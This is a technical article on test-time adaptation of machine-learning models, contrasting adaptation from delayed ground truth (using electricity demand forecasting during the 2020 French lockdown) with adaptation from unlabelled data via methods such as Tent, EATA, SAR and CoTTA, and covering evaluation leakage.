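# Test-time adaptation with delayed ground truth, compared with adaptation from unlabelled test data

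## Distribution shift and what a deployed model can learn from

A machine-learning model learns from past examples how inputs relate to answers, and this works as long as new data resemble the old. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it usually makes the model's answers worse. One response is test-time adaptation (TTA), which changes a trained model, or a small module attached to it, while the model is in use. Another is to leave the model frozen, meaning unchanged. A frozen model needs no upkeep and cannot be damaged by a bad update, so it is the baseline that any adaptation must beat.

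A good running example is a model that forecasts electricity demand on a national grid for each of the next 24 hours, using the calendar, the temperature and recent demand. Operators plan around forecasts of this length because storage is expensive and supply has to match demand at every moment. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cutting the error by 1% saves a utility several hundred thousand US dollars per gigawatt of peak demand. The model is attractive for adaptation because the meters have recorded the actual demand a day after each forecast, so nobody has to label the data.

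Many image classifiers receive no labels after deployment. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a cat detector in a smart cat door, which the maker installs in a customer's home and never updates. The camera keeps producing pictures, but nobody labels which ones show a cat. If the customer moves the door to a darker hallway, the detector has only the new pictures and its own outputs to learn from.

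A distribution shift made an electricity demand model much less accurate during the French lockdown of 2020. EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts with generalized additive models, which add up one smooth curve per input (or pair of inputs). Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, trained such a model on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.39% of actual demand from September 2019 until mid-March 2020, and 4.83% in the first month of lockdown. The error rose because businesses had closed, people were at home, and every weekday had taken on the demand profile of a Saturday.

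### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the inputs and y for the answer. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

where p(y | x) is the distribution of answers for a given input. The kinds of shift differ in which factor moves and which one stays put. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, a survey of more than 400 papers, define them in this form.

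In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. A summer hotter than any in the training data is an example. Households respond to 38 degrees just as they would have five years earlier, but the model had few or no examples of such temperatures from which to learn that response.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. This assumption fits problems where the answer causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. It does not cleanly fit the 24-hour forecast, because demand does not cause the weather. Machine-learning work on label shift also mostly deals with classification, as *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) notes. The assumption better fits the task of detecting from a home's meter readings on the same grid whether an electric car is charging there, because the car causes the readings. As more households buy cars, the share of charging homes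 rises, but the readings from a charging home look the same as before.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. The lockdown is the obvious example, because a cold Tuesday in late March 2020 had the same calendar and temperature inputs as a cold Tuesday a year earlier but much lower demand. Xiao and Snoek's strict definition also requires p(x) to stay fixed, which seldom happens in real events. Here p(x) changed too, because EDF's model also took the previous day's and previous week's demand as inputs, and those fell almost as soon as the lockdown began. When Obst and colleagues let the model's coefficients adjust, only those on past demand changed appreciably. Monday's coefficient on the previous day's demand dropped sharply and Saturday's rose. The old model had learned that demand climbs from Sunday to Monday and falls from Friday to Saturday, and both changes were smaller under lockdown.

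Shifts also differ in speed. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) treats the pandemic and wildfires as sudden changes in electricity demand in Alberta, Canada, and the spread of rooftop solar panels as a gradual one. Speed matters when ground truth arrives late. A day-old measurement of demand is still nearly current if rooftop solar is causing the shift, but it may be out of date in the first week of a lockdown.

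How far a method can get with the inputs alone depends on the kind of shift. Dive into Deep Learning corrects for covariate shift without new labels by retraining on the old examples, each weighted by the ratio of p(x) in the new data to p(x) in the old. A classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones provides the ratio. The method fails for inputs that had no chance of occurring in training, since their weight would be infinite. It also needs the old training data, which a deployed system may no longer have.

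Label shift requires a different calculation. Suppose the car-charging detector flags 90% of the homes where a car is charging and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that it now flags 22% of all homes. If p is the true share of charging homes, then 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.22, which gives p = 0.20. The utility can estimate the new share this way without checking any homes, but the estimate depends on the assumption that the 90% and 5% rates still hold.

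Concept shift has no such remedy. In the textbook's extreme case, all cats become dogs overnight and all dogs become cats, so every answer is wrong even though the pictures are unchanged. No method that uses only inputs can detect this change. Real concept shifts are milder and often leave some trace in the inputs, as the lockdown did, but a forecaster still discovers a drop in temperature-adjusted demand by comparing forecasts with outcomes. The large majority of the test-time adaptation methods in Xiao and Snoek's survey address covariate shift, because the standard setting supplies only unlabelled test data.

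### Predict, reveal, update

In the simplest form of learning from a stream, an input arrives, the model makes its prediction, the true answer follows at once, and the learner updates the model before the next input. The more realistic version has a delay in it. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, write out one step of the loop for image streams whose labels take d steps to arrive. With the order of events kept and the wording simplified, step t goes like this:

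1. A batch of new inputs arrives, without answers.
2. The model predicts the answers.
3. The true answers for the inputs of step t − d arrive.
4. The researchers score the new predictions against the true answers for step t, which they have on file but withhold from the model.
5. The learner updates the model. It may use all labelled examples up to step t − d, and also the unlabelled inputs that have arrived since.

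In forecasting, part of the delay is unavoidable. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) point out in *Training on the Future* that the label of a forecast with a horizon of H steps does not exist until H steps later, and that metering, verification and data pipelines add further lag. In the running example, the steps are hourly and H is 24, so a forecast issued at midnight covers the hours up to the following midnight, and the last of the values it predicts does not exist until then. If the grid company needs six more hours to check its meter data, the delay d is 30 steps and the extra lag, d − H, is 6. A fair test of an adaptation method has to withhold each label until this delay has passed, or the update will use values from the future.

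Delays elsewhere can be far longer. Botos and colleagues give the example of patients recovering from surgery, where doctors need several weeks of checks before they can label the data as showing recovery or complications. By the time someone has trained a model on those labels, the newest patients may be following a different trend.

In demand forecasting, yesterday's demand is both the true value for an earlier forecast and an input to the next one. A frozen forecaster therefore keeps receiving the ground truth, but it cannot revise the relation it learned between yesterday's demand and tomorrow's. EDF's frozen model had the previous day's demand among its inputs throughout the lockdown, and its error was still 4.83%. Adaptation uses the same values a second time, as targets, to correct that relation.

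Because labels arrive late, the central trade-off in test-time adaptation is between current data that doesn't show which answers are right and older data with labels that do.

Adapting from delayed labels and adapting immediately from unlabelled data can both work poorly during extreme events, when a grid operator most wants a corrected forecast. According to *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026), informative samples are scarce in these events, labels may come late, and rapid updates can be unstable.

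### Which signal is available

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, write the update step in a general form:

φ⁺ = Update(φ; D, F)

Here φ is the part of the system that the method may change, D is the set of test inputs, and F is any external feedback, which may be empty. Settings differ most in what F contains.

| Signal | Example | What the update has to work with |
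|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | The cat door | New inputs and the model's own outputs |
| True targets after a delay | The 24-hour demand forecast | The complete right answer for every old input |
| Labels on request | A utility sends an engineer to check whether a car is charging | Right answers for the few inputs worth paying for |
| Only a score | A household reports that a charging alert was wrong | Whether an answer was good, without the right answer itself |

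A method that adapts from inputs alone needs a substitute for the missing labels. A common one is entropy minimisation, used in *Tent* (2020), which adjusts the model to make its class probabilities less spread out. Every such substitute relies on an assumption about how the model's outputs relate to the truth, for instance that confident predictions tend to be correct.

When ground truth arrives late, a model can still learn from it and needs no substitute. *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this. Test-time adaptation developed in computer vision, where researchers assumed there would be no labels because nobody can annotate images by hand as they come in. That assumption is false in forecasting. For example, a forecast of the next 30 days' electricity consumption can be checked in full after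 30 days. The update can then minimise the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecast and truth, which most forecasters also minimise in training.

Requested labels and scores fall between these two, because people have to supply the labels and a score alone doesn't identify the correct answer. The settings also overlap, since the demand forecaster and the image streams of Botos and colleagues both have delayed targets alongside fresh inputs. In the image streams, the delay lasts as long as the annotators need, whereas in forecasting most of it is the horizon, which more spending can't shorten.

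### Test-time adaptation and online learning

Learning from revealed answers is much older than the term test-time adaptation, and most of the older work is called online learning. Kim and colleagues distinguish the two by their starting point. Online forecasting trains a forecaster from scratch on the stream, while test-time adaptation starts with one that is already trained. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes them by what is trained. Online learning keeps training the forecaster itself, while test-time adaptation freezes the deployed forecaster and trains small modules around it, called adapters, that correct its inputs or outputs. The argument for freezing is that a few days of revealed answers are weak grounds for overwriting what the model learned from years of data.

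*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) distinguishes continual learning, which receives labelled data for each task, from continual test-time adaptation, which receives only unlabelled test data. By that definition, updating a demand forecaster with yesterday's meter readings would not count as test-time adaptation. Forecasting researchers use the term for such updates anyway, and their broader definition allows a comparison between learning from delayed ground truth and learning from unlabelled data.

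In practice, the line between adapting and retraining is blurred, as shown by two approaches Obst and colleagues used to forecast demand during the French lockdown. In the first, they froze the model's curves and multiplied each by a correction factor, so that only ten numbers could change. After each day's demand came in, a Kalman filter (a standard method for tracking a quantity that drifts) adjusted those numbers in proportion to the latest forecast error. This resembles an adapter on a frozen model. In the second, they fine-tuned all the model's coefficients, taking a few dozen gradient steps at each update. This changes the whole model, as online learning does, but it starts from the trained values.

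Over the first month of lockdown the best Kalman version had an error of 2.73% and the fine-tuned model 2.78%, against 4.83% for the frozen one. So it made almost no difference how much of the model was free to move. Something else made a large difference. The researchers had told the best Kalman version the date on which the lockdown began, so that it could discount what it had learned before. An otherwise identical filter without the date reached only 3.66%, and a static one, which gave every past day equal weight, reached 4.81%, barely better than no adaptation at all. The fine-tuned model had the date as well, in effect, since it trained on lockdown data. Revealed answers were available to all of these methods, and they paid off fully only where recent answers could outweigh old ones. (All the models received observed temperatures in place of weather forecasts, so errors in real operation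 would be somewhat higher, but this applies to every method in the comparison.)

The energy crisis of winter 2022–23 gives a second case. French demand fell 10% below its historical trend, and a static model kept forecasting too much. Doumèche and colleagues fitted time-varying correction factors to curves they had estimated beforehand, and refitted the factors as new demand figures came in. This cut the error from 3.0% for their static model to 1.5%, mostly by removing the steady overestimate. They call the method online learning, though a researcher in test-time adaptation would recognise it as a frozen model with a small correction on top.

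## Adapting from unlabelled test data alone

Some models, such as the detector in the cat door, never receive labels. The methods for adapting them come almost entirely from image classification. Each method replaces the missing labels with an assumption about either how the shift came about or which outputs are likely to be right.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x inside the network:

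x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learned in training. A frozen network keeps the μ and σ of its training data. If the cat door moves to a darker hallway, the values of features that depend on brightness drop, and the old μ no longer centres them.

The simplest adaptation method recomputes μ and σ from each batch of test pictures. It doesn't minimise a loss or change any trained parameters. Researchers usually test it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of 10,000 small pictures in ten classes, each with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. *Tent* reports that this method cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3% at the highest strength.

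The method assumes that the test batch has about the same mix of classes as the training data. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, show why this matters with a one-dimensional model. Two equally common classes have inputs scattered around +2 and −2 with standard deviation 1, and the classifier's threshold is 0. Adaptation moves the threshold to the mean of the test inputs. If a faulty sensor adds 1 to every input, the mean becomes 1, and by their formulas the correction cuts the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. If instead the sensor is fine but the positive class has grown to 75% of the data, the mean is again 1, and the same correction raises the error from 2.3% to 11.9%. The best threshold in this case is slightly below 0, because positives are more common.

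The same thing happens with real images. In *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, Jang and Chung (2024) made the most common class in CIFAR-10-C 100 times as frequent as the rarest, and re-estimated statistics then did worse than the frozen model. To correct the resulting confusions, they trained a small module before deployment, which requires the labelled training data, drawn in batches with skewed class mixes. The module added 18.1 points of accuracy at an imbalance of 100 to 1 and 5.7 points at 10 to 1.

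### Entropy minimisation

Tent starts from re-estimated statistics and adds a loss. The loss is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. It passes the pictures through the network, computing new values of μ and σ in each layer.
2. It outputs the predictions.
3. It averages H over the batch and moves every γ and β one gradient step in the direction that lowers the average.
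4. It keeps the new γ and β for the next batch.

These scales and offsets make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Updating all the model's parameters never improved on the frozen model in the *Tent* experiments.

An entropy-minimising step can make a wrong prediction more confident. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives probability p = 0.7 to the wrong class. Its logit z, the logarithm of the odds, is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The slope of the entropy with respect to the logit is −z·p(1 − p) = −0.178. A gradient step with learning rate 1 subtracts this slope, so the logit rises to 1.025 and the probability of the wrong class to about 0.74. A supervised step, which uses the true label, has loss −ln(1 − p) with slope p = 0.7, so the logit falls to 0.147 and the probability of the wrong class to about 0.54. One more supervised step would make the right class the more probable one.

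An entropy step on a single logit can never change the predicted class, since it always pushes the probability away from 0.5. Tent changes predictions only because all pictures share the same γ and β. The push is strongest at a probability of about 0.82 and vanishes at 0.5, so pictures the model is fairly confident about have more influence on γ and β, and the resulting changes can alter its predictions for doubtful ones. This helps if the fairly confident predictions are mostly right. Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% when the researchers applied a model trained on photographed house numbers to handwritten digits. In the opposite direction, which is much harder, Tent raised the frozen model's error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

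Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, turn this requirement into a formal condition. Write ψ for the average unsupervised loss and ℓ for the average true loss. Their guarantees need

⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

for some α > 0 and a small ζ ≥ 0, which means that the two gradients must point in roughly the same direction. In the example the slopes are −0.178 and 0.7, so they point in opposite directions. If the favoured class had been the right one, the supervised slope would have been −0.3 and the two would have agreed. The condition concerns averages, so a batch can contain some mistakes and still satisfy it. But checking it requires ∇ℓ, and therefore labels.

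### Filters and resets: EATA and SAR

Later methods are designed to keep bad predictions out of the update. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA, which skips every picture whose prediction entropy H exceeds a threshold H₀ and weights the others by exp(H₀ − H), so the most confident predictions count most. It also skips pictures whose predictions closely resemble the running average of earlier ones, which saves computation. A model adapted to corrupted pictures often gets worse on ordinary ones. To limit this forgetting, EATA adds a penalty Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ°)², where θᵢ° is a parameter's original value and ωᵢ measures its importance to the original task.

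A common choice for H₀ is 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes this is 0.277, and only predictions with a confidence above about 0.92 pass the filter. The filter therefore removes uncertain mistakes, such as the one at 0.7, but a confident mistake at 0.95 would still count, and with a high weight.

SAR addresses collapse, in which the model ends up giving every picture the same class. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed this in a network adapting to severely noisy pictures by minimising entropy. The size of the gradient suddenly jumped and then fell almost to zero, as expected once the model is certain of everything. They also identified three conditions in which adaptation often fails: several kinds of shift mixed together, small batches, and class proportions that change along the stream. All three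 worsen the estimates of μ and σ. They therefore first recommend using networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute statistics for each picture separately.

These networks can still collapse, so SAR adds three safeguards. It filters by entropy, as EATA does. It then minimises the highest entropy found within a small distance ρ of the current parameters,

max H(x; θ + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

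which favours regions where a bad update changes little. Finally, it restores the original parameters whenever the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously low. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends SAR, also regularises the network's internal features, because these can collapse too.

### Pseudo-labels and CoTTA

Pseudo-labelling takes the model's own answer ŷ as if it were the truth. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, write the objective as

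min over θ of E[ w(x) · d(ŷ, p(y | x; θ)) ]

where d measures the distance between the pseudo-label and the prediction, and w(x) lets the method ignore doubtful cases. In the worked example, a pseudo-label step with the usual cross-entropy loss takes the wrong class from 0.7 to 0.76, slightly further than the entropy step.

Much of the research is therefore on improving pseudo-labels. SHOT computes the average feature vector of each predicted class and relabels each picture with the class whose average is nearest. Other methods label a picture by a vote among its nearest neighbours, assuming that similar pictures belong to the same class. A cautious variant picks a class at random from those the model did not choose and trains the model to avoid it. When there are ten classes and the model's answer is wrong, this negative label is still correct eight times in nine, but it carries much less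 information than a positive label.

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced the problem of adapting to a stream that keeps changing, such as the view from a car as the weather and time of day change. Its method, CoTTA, trains the network on pseudo-labels from a teacher, a second copy of the network whose weights are a slow moving average of the adapting network's weights. CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of each picture to produce the pseudo-labels. At every step it also resets a random selection of the adapting network's weights, usually 1%, to their original values so that errors cannot build up indefinitely. At that rate, a given weight has an even chance of being reset within 69 steps.

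*Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation* (2025) found CoTTA sensitive to these settings and used a confidence threshold of 0.62 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.52 on its 100-class version and 0.1 on ImageNet-C, a similar benchmark with 1,000 classes. Someone who deploys CoTTA without labels has no direct way to find the right value.

### Test-time training on a self-supervised task

Test-time training adapts the model using a second task whose labels can be generated automatically, so it doesn't rely on the model's own predictions. The task is usually to recognise how far an image has been rotated. During initial training, the network learns to predict both class and rotation, with shared early layers and a separate output for each task. When a test image arrives, the method rotates it, updates the shared layers to reduce the rotation error, and then predicts the class.

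The program chose the rotation angle, so this loss cannot fall merely because the model has become more confident. The method instead assumes that features useful for predicting rotation are also useful for classification. A photograph taken from directly overhead may have no right way up, in which case predicting its rotation teaches the model little. The method also has to be planned before training, so it cannot be applied to a model that is already in use. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption severity, *Tent* reports an error of 17.5% for test-time training, 15.7% for pseudo-labels and 14.3% for Tent itself. Updating only the normalization statistics gave 17.3%, so the self-supervised task did no better than the simplest method in this comparison.

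### Correcting the outputs

If only the class proportions have changed, the network itself can stay as it is. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) estimates how much more or less common each class has become. Let p stand for the training distribution, q for the new one, and ŷ for the model's prediction. Then

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ, y) w(y), with w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

where the sum runs over the true classes y. The left side comes from counting predictions on new data and p(ŷ, y) from old labelled data, so the weights w are the only unknowns. There is one equation per class, and the method works as long as the equations are independent.

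The car-charging detector now flags 22% of homes. If cars were charging in 10% of the training homes, the equations give weights of 2 for charging and 0.89 for not charging. The utility then multiplies each home's predicted odds by 2/0.89 = 2.25. A predicted probability of 0.40 rises to 0.60, which changes the detector's answer from no to yes.

Other methods also avoid gradients, which makes them fast because they need no backward pass through the network, but they make different assumptions. LAME adjusts the output probabilities so that pictures with similar features receive similar labels. T3A keeps all the weights fixed and moves only the prototype of each class, the reference point against which the classifier compares a picture. NEO recentres the network's internal features.

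### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a concept shift

No method in this family can adapt to the overnight swap of cats and dogs. To see why, suppose two worlds have the same p(x) but opposite answers to a yes-or-no question about every input. A learner that receives only inputs gets identical data in both worlds and so produces the same model. If that model is wrong 20% of the time in one world, it is wrong 80% of the time in the other. The error averaged over the two worlds is 50% whatever the learner does, even if it collects more inputs.

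Jhawar and Wang give a less extreme case with three types of input.

| Input type | Share of inputs | Truly "yes" in world A | Truly "yes" in world B | Frozen model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 25% | 75% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 25% | 67.5% | 31.5% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 30% | 18.75% | 6.25% | No | No |

In world A, the frozen model is wrong 56.25% of the time and the adapted model 25%, so adapting is the right choice. In world B, the frozen model is wrong 21% of the time and the adapted model 52.75%, so adapting is the wrong choice. If the two worlds are equally likely, any rule that uses only unlabelled inputs to decide whether to adapt will be wrong half the time. This problem is harder than telling the faulty sensor from the growing class, where the two cases shared a mean but could be distinguished by plotting all the inputs.

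Without labels, the operator also cannot find out afterwards whether adaptation helped. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the training distribution, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine p(y | x). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. Even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the operator cannot work out how large the sets must be to contain the true label often enough in every class. This can be estimated with labels, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many.

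The argument fails once an assumption, such as covariate shift or label shift, excludes one of the two worlds. Han and colleagues also list a limit on how much more probable any combination of input and label can become, which excludes the more extreme reversals. Unlabelled methods succeed where such an assumption is roughly true, as with image corruption, where blurring a photo of a cat doesn't change its label. The assumption was false for French electricity demand in March 2020.

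### Results on the standard benchmark

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran three of these methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and strength in CIFAR-10-C, in batches of 200 images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Strength | Frozen | New statistics only | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
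| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 |

Averaged over all 75 conditions, using new statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points and Tent raised it by 13.3, so minimising entropy added only about one point. Each method did worse than the frozen model in six or seven conditions. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate.

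EATA's resemblance to plain re-estimation probably comes from its similarity threshold. The researchers discarded any picture whose prediction had a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average. With ten equally common classes, that average is close to uniform, and even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with a uniform one. Almost every picture would therefore be discarded. With 1,000 classes, that similarity falls to about 0.03 and confident pictures are kept, so the result is weak evidence of how EATA performs on larger problems.

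Good results on corrupted images do not guarantee good results elsewhere. *Tent* brought no improvement on two test sets of new photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way as the originals, even though the frozen models made more errors on these than on the original test sets. In 2026, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* still lists reliance on synthetic corruption among the field's main gaps. It also notes that most evaluations cover at most tens of shifts, while a system in long use could meet hundreds or thousands.

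### Small batches and correlated streams

A small batch gives noisy statistics, and if the shift is small, the noise can do more harm than the shift. In Jhawar and Wang's one-dimensional model, adaptation helps only when the shift exceeds roughly √(μ² + σ²)/√n. Here n is the batch size, ±μ are the class centres, and σ is the standard deviation within each class. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the threshold is about 0.45 for a batch of 25 and 0.22 for a batch of 100. This fits the CIFAR-10-C results, where adaptation did harm under mild corruption.

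Correlation between pictures reduces the information in a batch. Successive pictures from a cat door may show the same cat, so 50 of them contain far less information than 50 pictures from separate visits. Zhou and colleagues account for this by dividing the batch size by 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ), where ϱ describes how slowly the dependence between batches fades. At ϱ = 0.25 the divisor is 5, so in their analysis a batch of 200 gives only the precision of 40 independent pictures.

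Changing only the order of the test images can change which method works best. Jhawar and Wang compared four adaptation methods with the frozen model on the same images in shuffled and correlated order. The best option differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs on the 100-class version of CIFAR-10-C, and in 33 of 36 pairs on DomainNet-126, which has natural shifts such as from photographs to drawings. Across all their test conditions, which deliberately included difficult streams, the frozen model was the best of the five options about half the time.

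The methods NOTE and RoTTA are designed for correlated streams. Both keep a small memory of recent pictures, balanced by predicted class, and adapt on that memory rather than on the latest batch. The model predicts these classes itself, so its errors can leave the memory unbalanced.

A selector that uses the order of the stream can also help. Jhawar and Wang trained one on how the frozen model's outputs varied from one stretch of the stream to the next. On the 100-class benchmark, it came within 0.3 points of always choosing the best method, while always keeping the frozen model fell 5 points short of it. The selector lost its advantage when they generated the streams at random, because order no longer determined the best choice.

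### Collapse

Recent work explains collapse as a feedback loop that starts from a bias. *CAMA* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, considers a batch in which the model already ranks the same class first for every image. Lowering the entropy then forces that class's share of the total probability towards 1. A prediction with entropy H has a top probability of at least e^(−H), so once the average entropy has fallen to 0.1, the favoured class holds at least 90% of the total. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that a model can also lower entropy just by inflating its logits. Multiplying the logit in the worked example by ten raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9998 without changing the answer.

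*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, a 2026 paper on medical imaging, reports experiments suggesting that collapse is more likely the further the model's predicted class proportions are from the true ones before adaptation begins. A hospital that knows roughly how many of its tissue samples contain tumours could use this gap as a warning sign, but an operator with no idea of the true proportions could not.

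Collapse does not always occur. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent on 256 consecutive batches of severely corrupted images without a reset and saw no sign of collapse. This may be because their frozen model was right more than half the time even at the highest corruption strength. *ZeroSiam* finds that the risk is greatest for weak starting models, whose entropy gradients are less reliable.

### The cost in time

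Most evaluations pause the data stream while the model adapts. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* kept the stream moving, so slower methods adapted to fewer batches. On ImageNet-C at the highest corruption strength, this raised Tent's error from 57.3% to 61.6% and SAR's from 56.2% to 63.4%. Plain re-estimation loses nothing under this evaluation because it adds almost no computation.

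*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) imposes stricter conditions. In one test, a new batch of 64 images arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, about as fast as the frozen model can process them, and every batch the system misses counts as wrong. In the table, AdaBN is one way of re-estimating statistics, and ETA is EATA without the penalty against forgetting.

| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Accuracy without a deadline | Accuracy with a deadline |
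|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 38.7 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| NEO | 38.8 | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| LAME | 40.3 | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 | 42.9% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| SAR | 195.2 | 44.1% | 7.8% |

Without a deadline, the entropy methods are well ahead, and ETA's filter adds more than five points over Tent. With the deadline, Tent and SAR fall below the frozen model because they miss most of the batches. LAME does poorly in both cases, but it was designed for correlated streams and these were shuffled.

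Another test gave each method one second of extra computing time and then froze it. The accuracy of Tent, ETA and SAR dropped to 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes, because their normalisation statistics had not settled after about 20 batches. A version of SHOT that keeps the statistics from training held its accuracy at 32.2%. An operator who wants to stop adapting partway through should therefore check which statistics the model will use afterwards.

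These limits depend on the hardware and on how fast the data arrive. An hourly demand forecast leaves plenty of time for a gradient step, and so does a camera that takes a picture only when a cat approaches.

### Regression

Entropy minimisation needs a probability for each possible answer. A classifier outputs these probabilities, but most regression models output a single number, such as tomorrow's demand at noon, which has no entropy to minimise. Having the model output an uncertainty as well does not solve the problem. If the forecast is a normal distribution with standard deviation s, its entropy is ½ ln(2πe s²), which does not depend on the mean, so minimising it narrows the error bars without indicating whether the forecast should go up or down.

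Basic pseudo-labelling also provides no training signal. If the target is the model's own forecast, the squared error and its gradient are both zero.

In *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) instead align features, adapting the model so that its internal features have the same distribution on test data as on training data. Aligning all features, as methods for classification do, was ineffective or even harmful. In regression models the features vary mostly within a small subspace, and many of the remaining dimensions have little influence on the output, so aligning them achieves little. Their method finds the subspace that matters for the output and aligns the features only there.

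Alignment still assumes that the relationship between features and correct outputs hasn't changed. During the lockdown, part of the change in EDF's inputs came from a real fall in demand. Aligning the model's features for those days with its features for ordinary days would tend to push its forecasts back up towards ordinary demand, when overestimated demand was the error that needed correcting.

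## When a true target becomes usable, and how evaluations leak the future

True demand figures would have shown that overestimate, but only after those hours had passed. Leakage means updating a model during a test with values the operator would not yet have had. Several well-known forecasting tests contained leakage, and removing it changed which methods performed best.

### The timeline of one forecast

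In *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhao and Shen (2025) illustrate the timing with a three-step horizon. A forecast made at time 5 covers times 6, 7 and 8. Its target matures at time 8, when the last of the three values arrives. If the operator needs two more steps to check the data, the extra lag is 2, the delay d is 3 + 2 = 5, and the complete target becomes usable at time 10.

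| Time now | Usable part of the target, no extra lag | Usable part of the target, extra lag of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | None |
| 6 | Value for time 6 | None |
| 7 | Values for 6 and 7 | None |
| 8 | Complete | Value for time 6 |
| 9 | Complete | Values for 6 and 7 |
| 10 | Complete | Complete |

A learner with no extra lag may use the value for time 6 at time 6, because that value has already been observed. Also using the values for times 7 and 8 at that point is leakage.

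In general, the complete target of a forecast made at time s is usable from time s + d. If the grid company issues a forecast every hour and the delay d is 30 hours, then at any time the latest 30 forecasts, including the one just made, do not yet have a complete usable target.

Fentazi and colleagues apply the extra lag to the targets but not to the inputs. For the grid company, this would mean raw meter readings go straight into the next forecast, while only checked readings serve as targets. Anyone reporting a test should state this assumption. If the inputs were late too, the frozen model would also get worse, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of late labels.

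Learning in batches adds a further delay. Under the rule Wang and colleagues propose, a batch of consecutive forecasts becomes usable only when every target in it has matured. In a batch of 48 hourly forecasts, the oldest target becomes usable 47 hours later than it would on its own.

The wait also depends on how the model produces its forecast. Some models predict one step ahead, feed the prediction back in as an input and repeat until they reach the horizon. Such a model can learn from each new value as soon as it arrives, because it is trained to predict only one step ahead. But its errors build up over a long horizon, and Zhao and Shen note that models predicting all H values at once tend to be more accurate. These models normally train on complete targets, so they have to wait for the whole horizon.

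### From the next word to a loan default

The length of the delay varies enormously between tasks.

| Task | When the full answer is available |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word of a text | As soon as the next word appears |
| Forecasting electricity demand for 24 hours | After 24 hours, plus any time for checking the meters |
| Predicting whether a click on an advertisement leads to a sale | When the advertiser stops counting, for instance after 30 days |
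| Predicting whether a borrower will default | When the loan ends, possibly after several years |

Predicting the next word of a text is the simplest case. The horizon and the delay are both one step, so a learner can update after every word without using future data.

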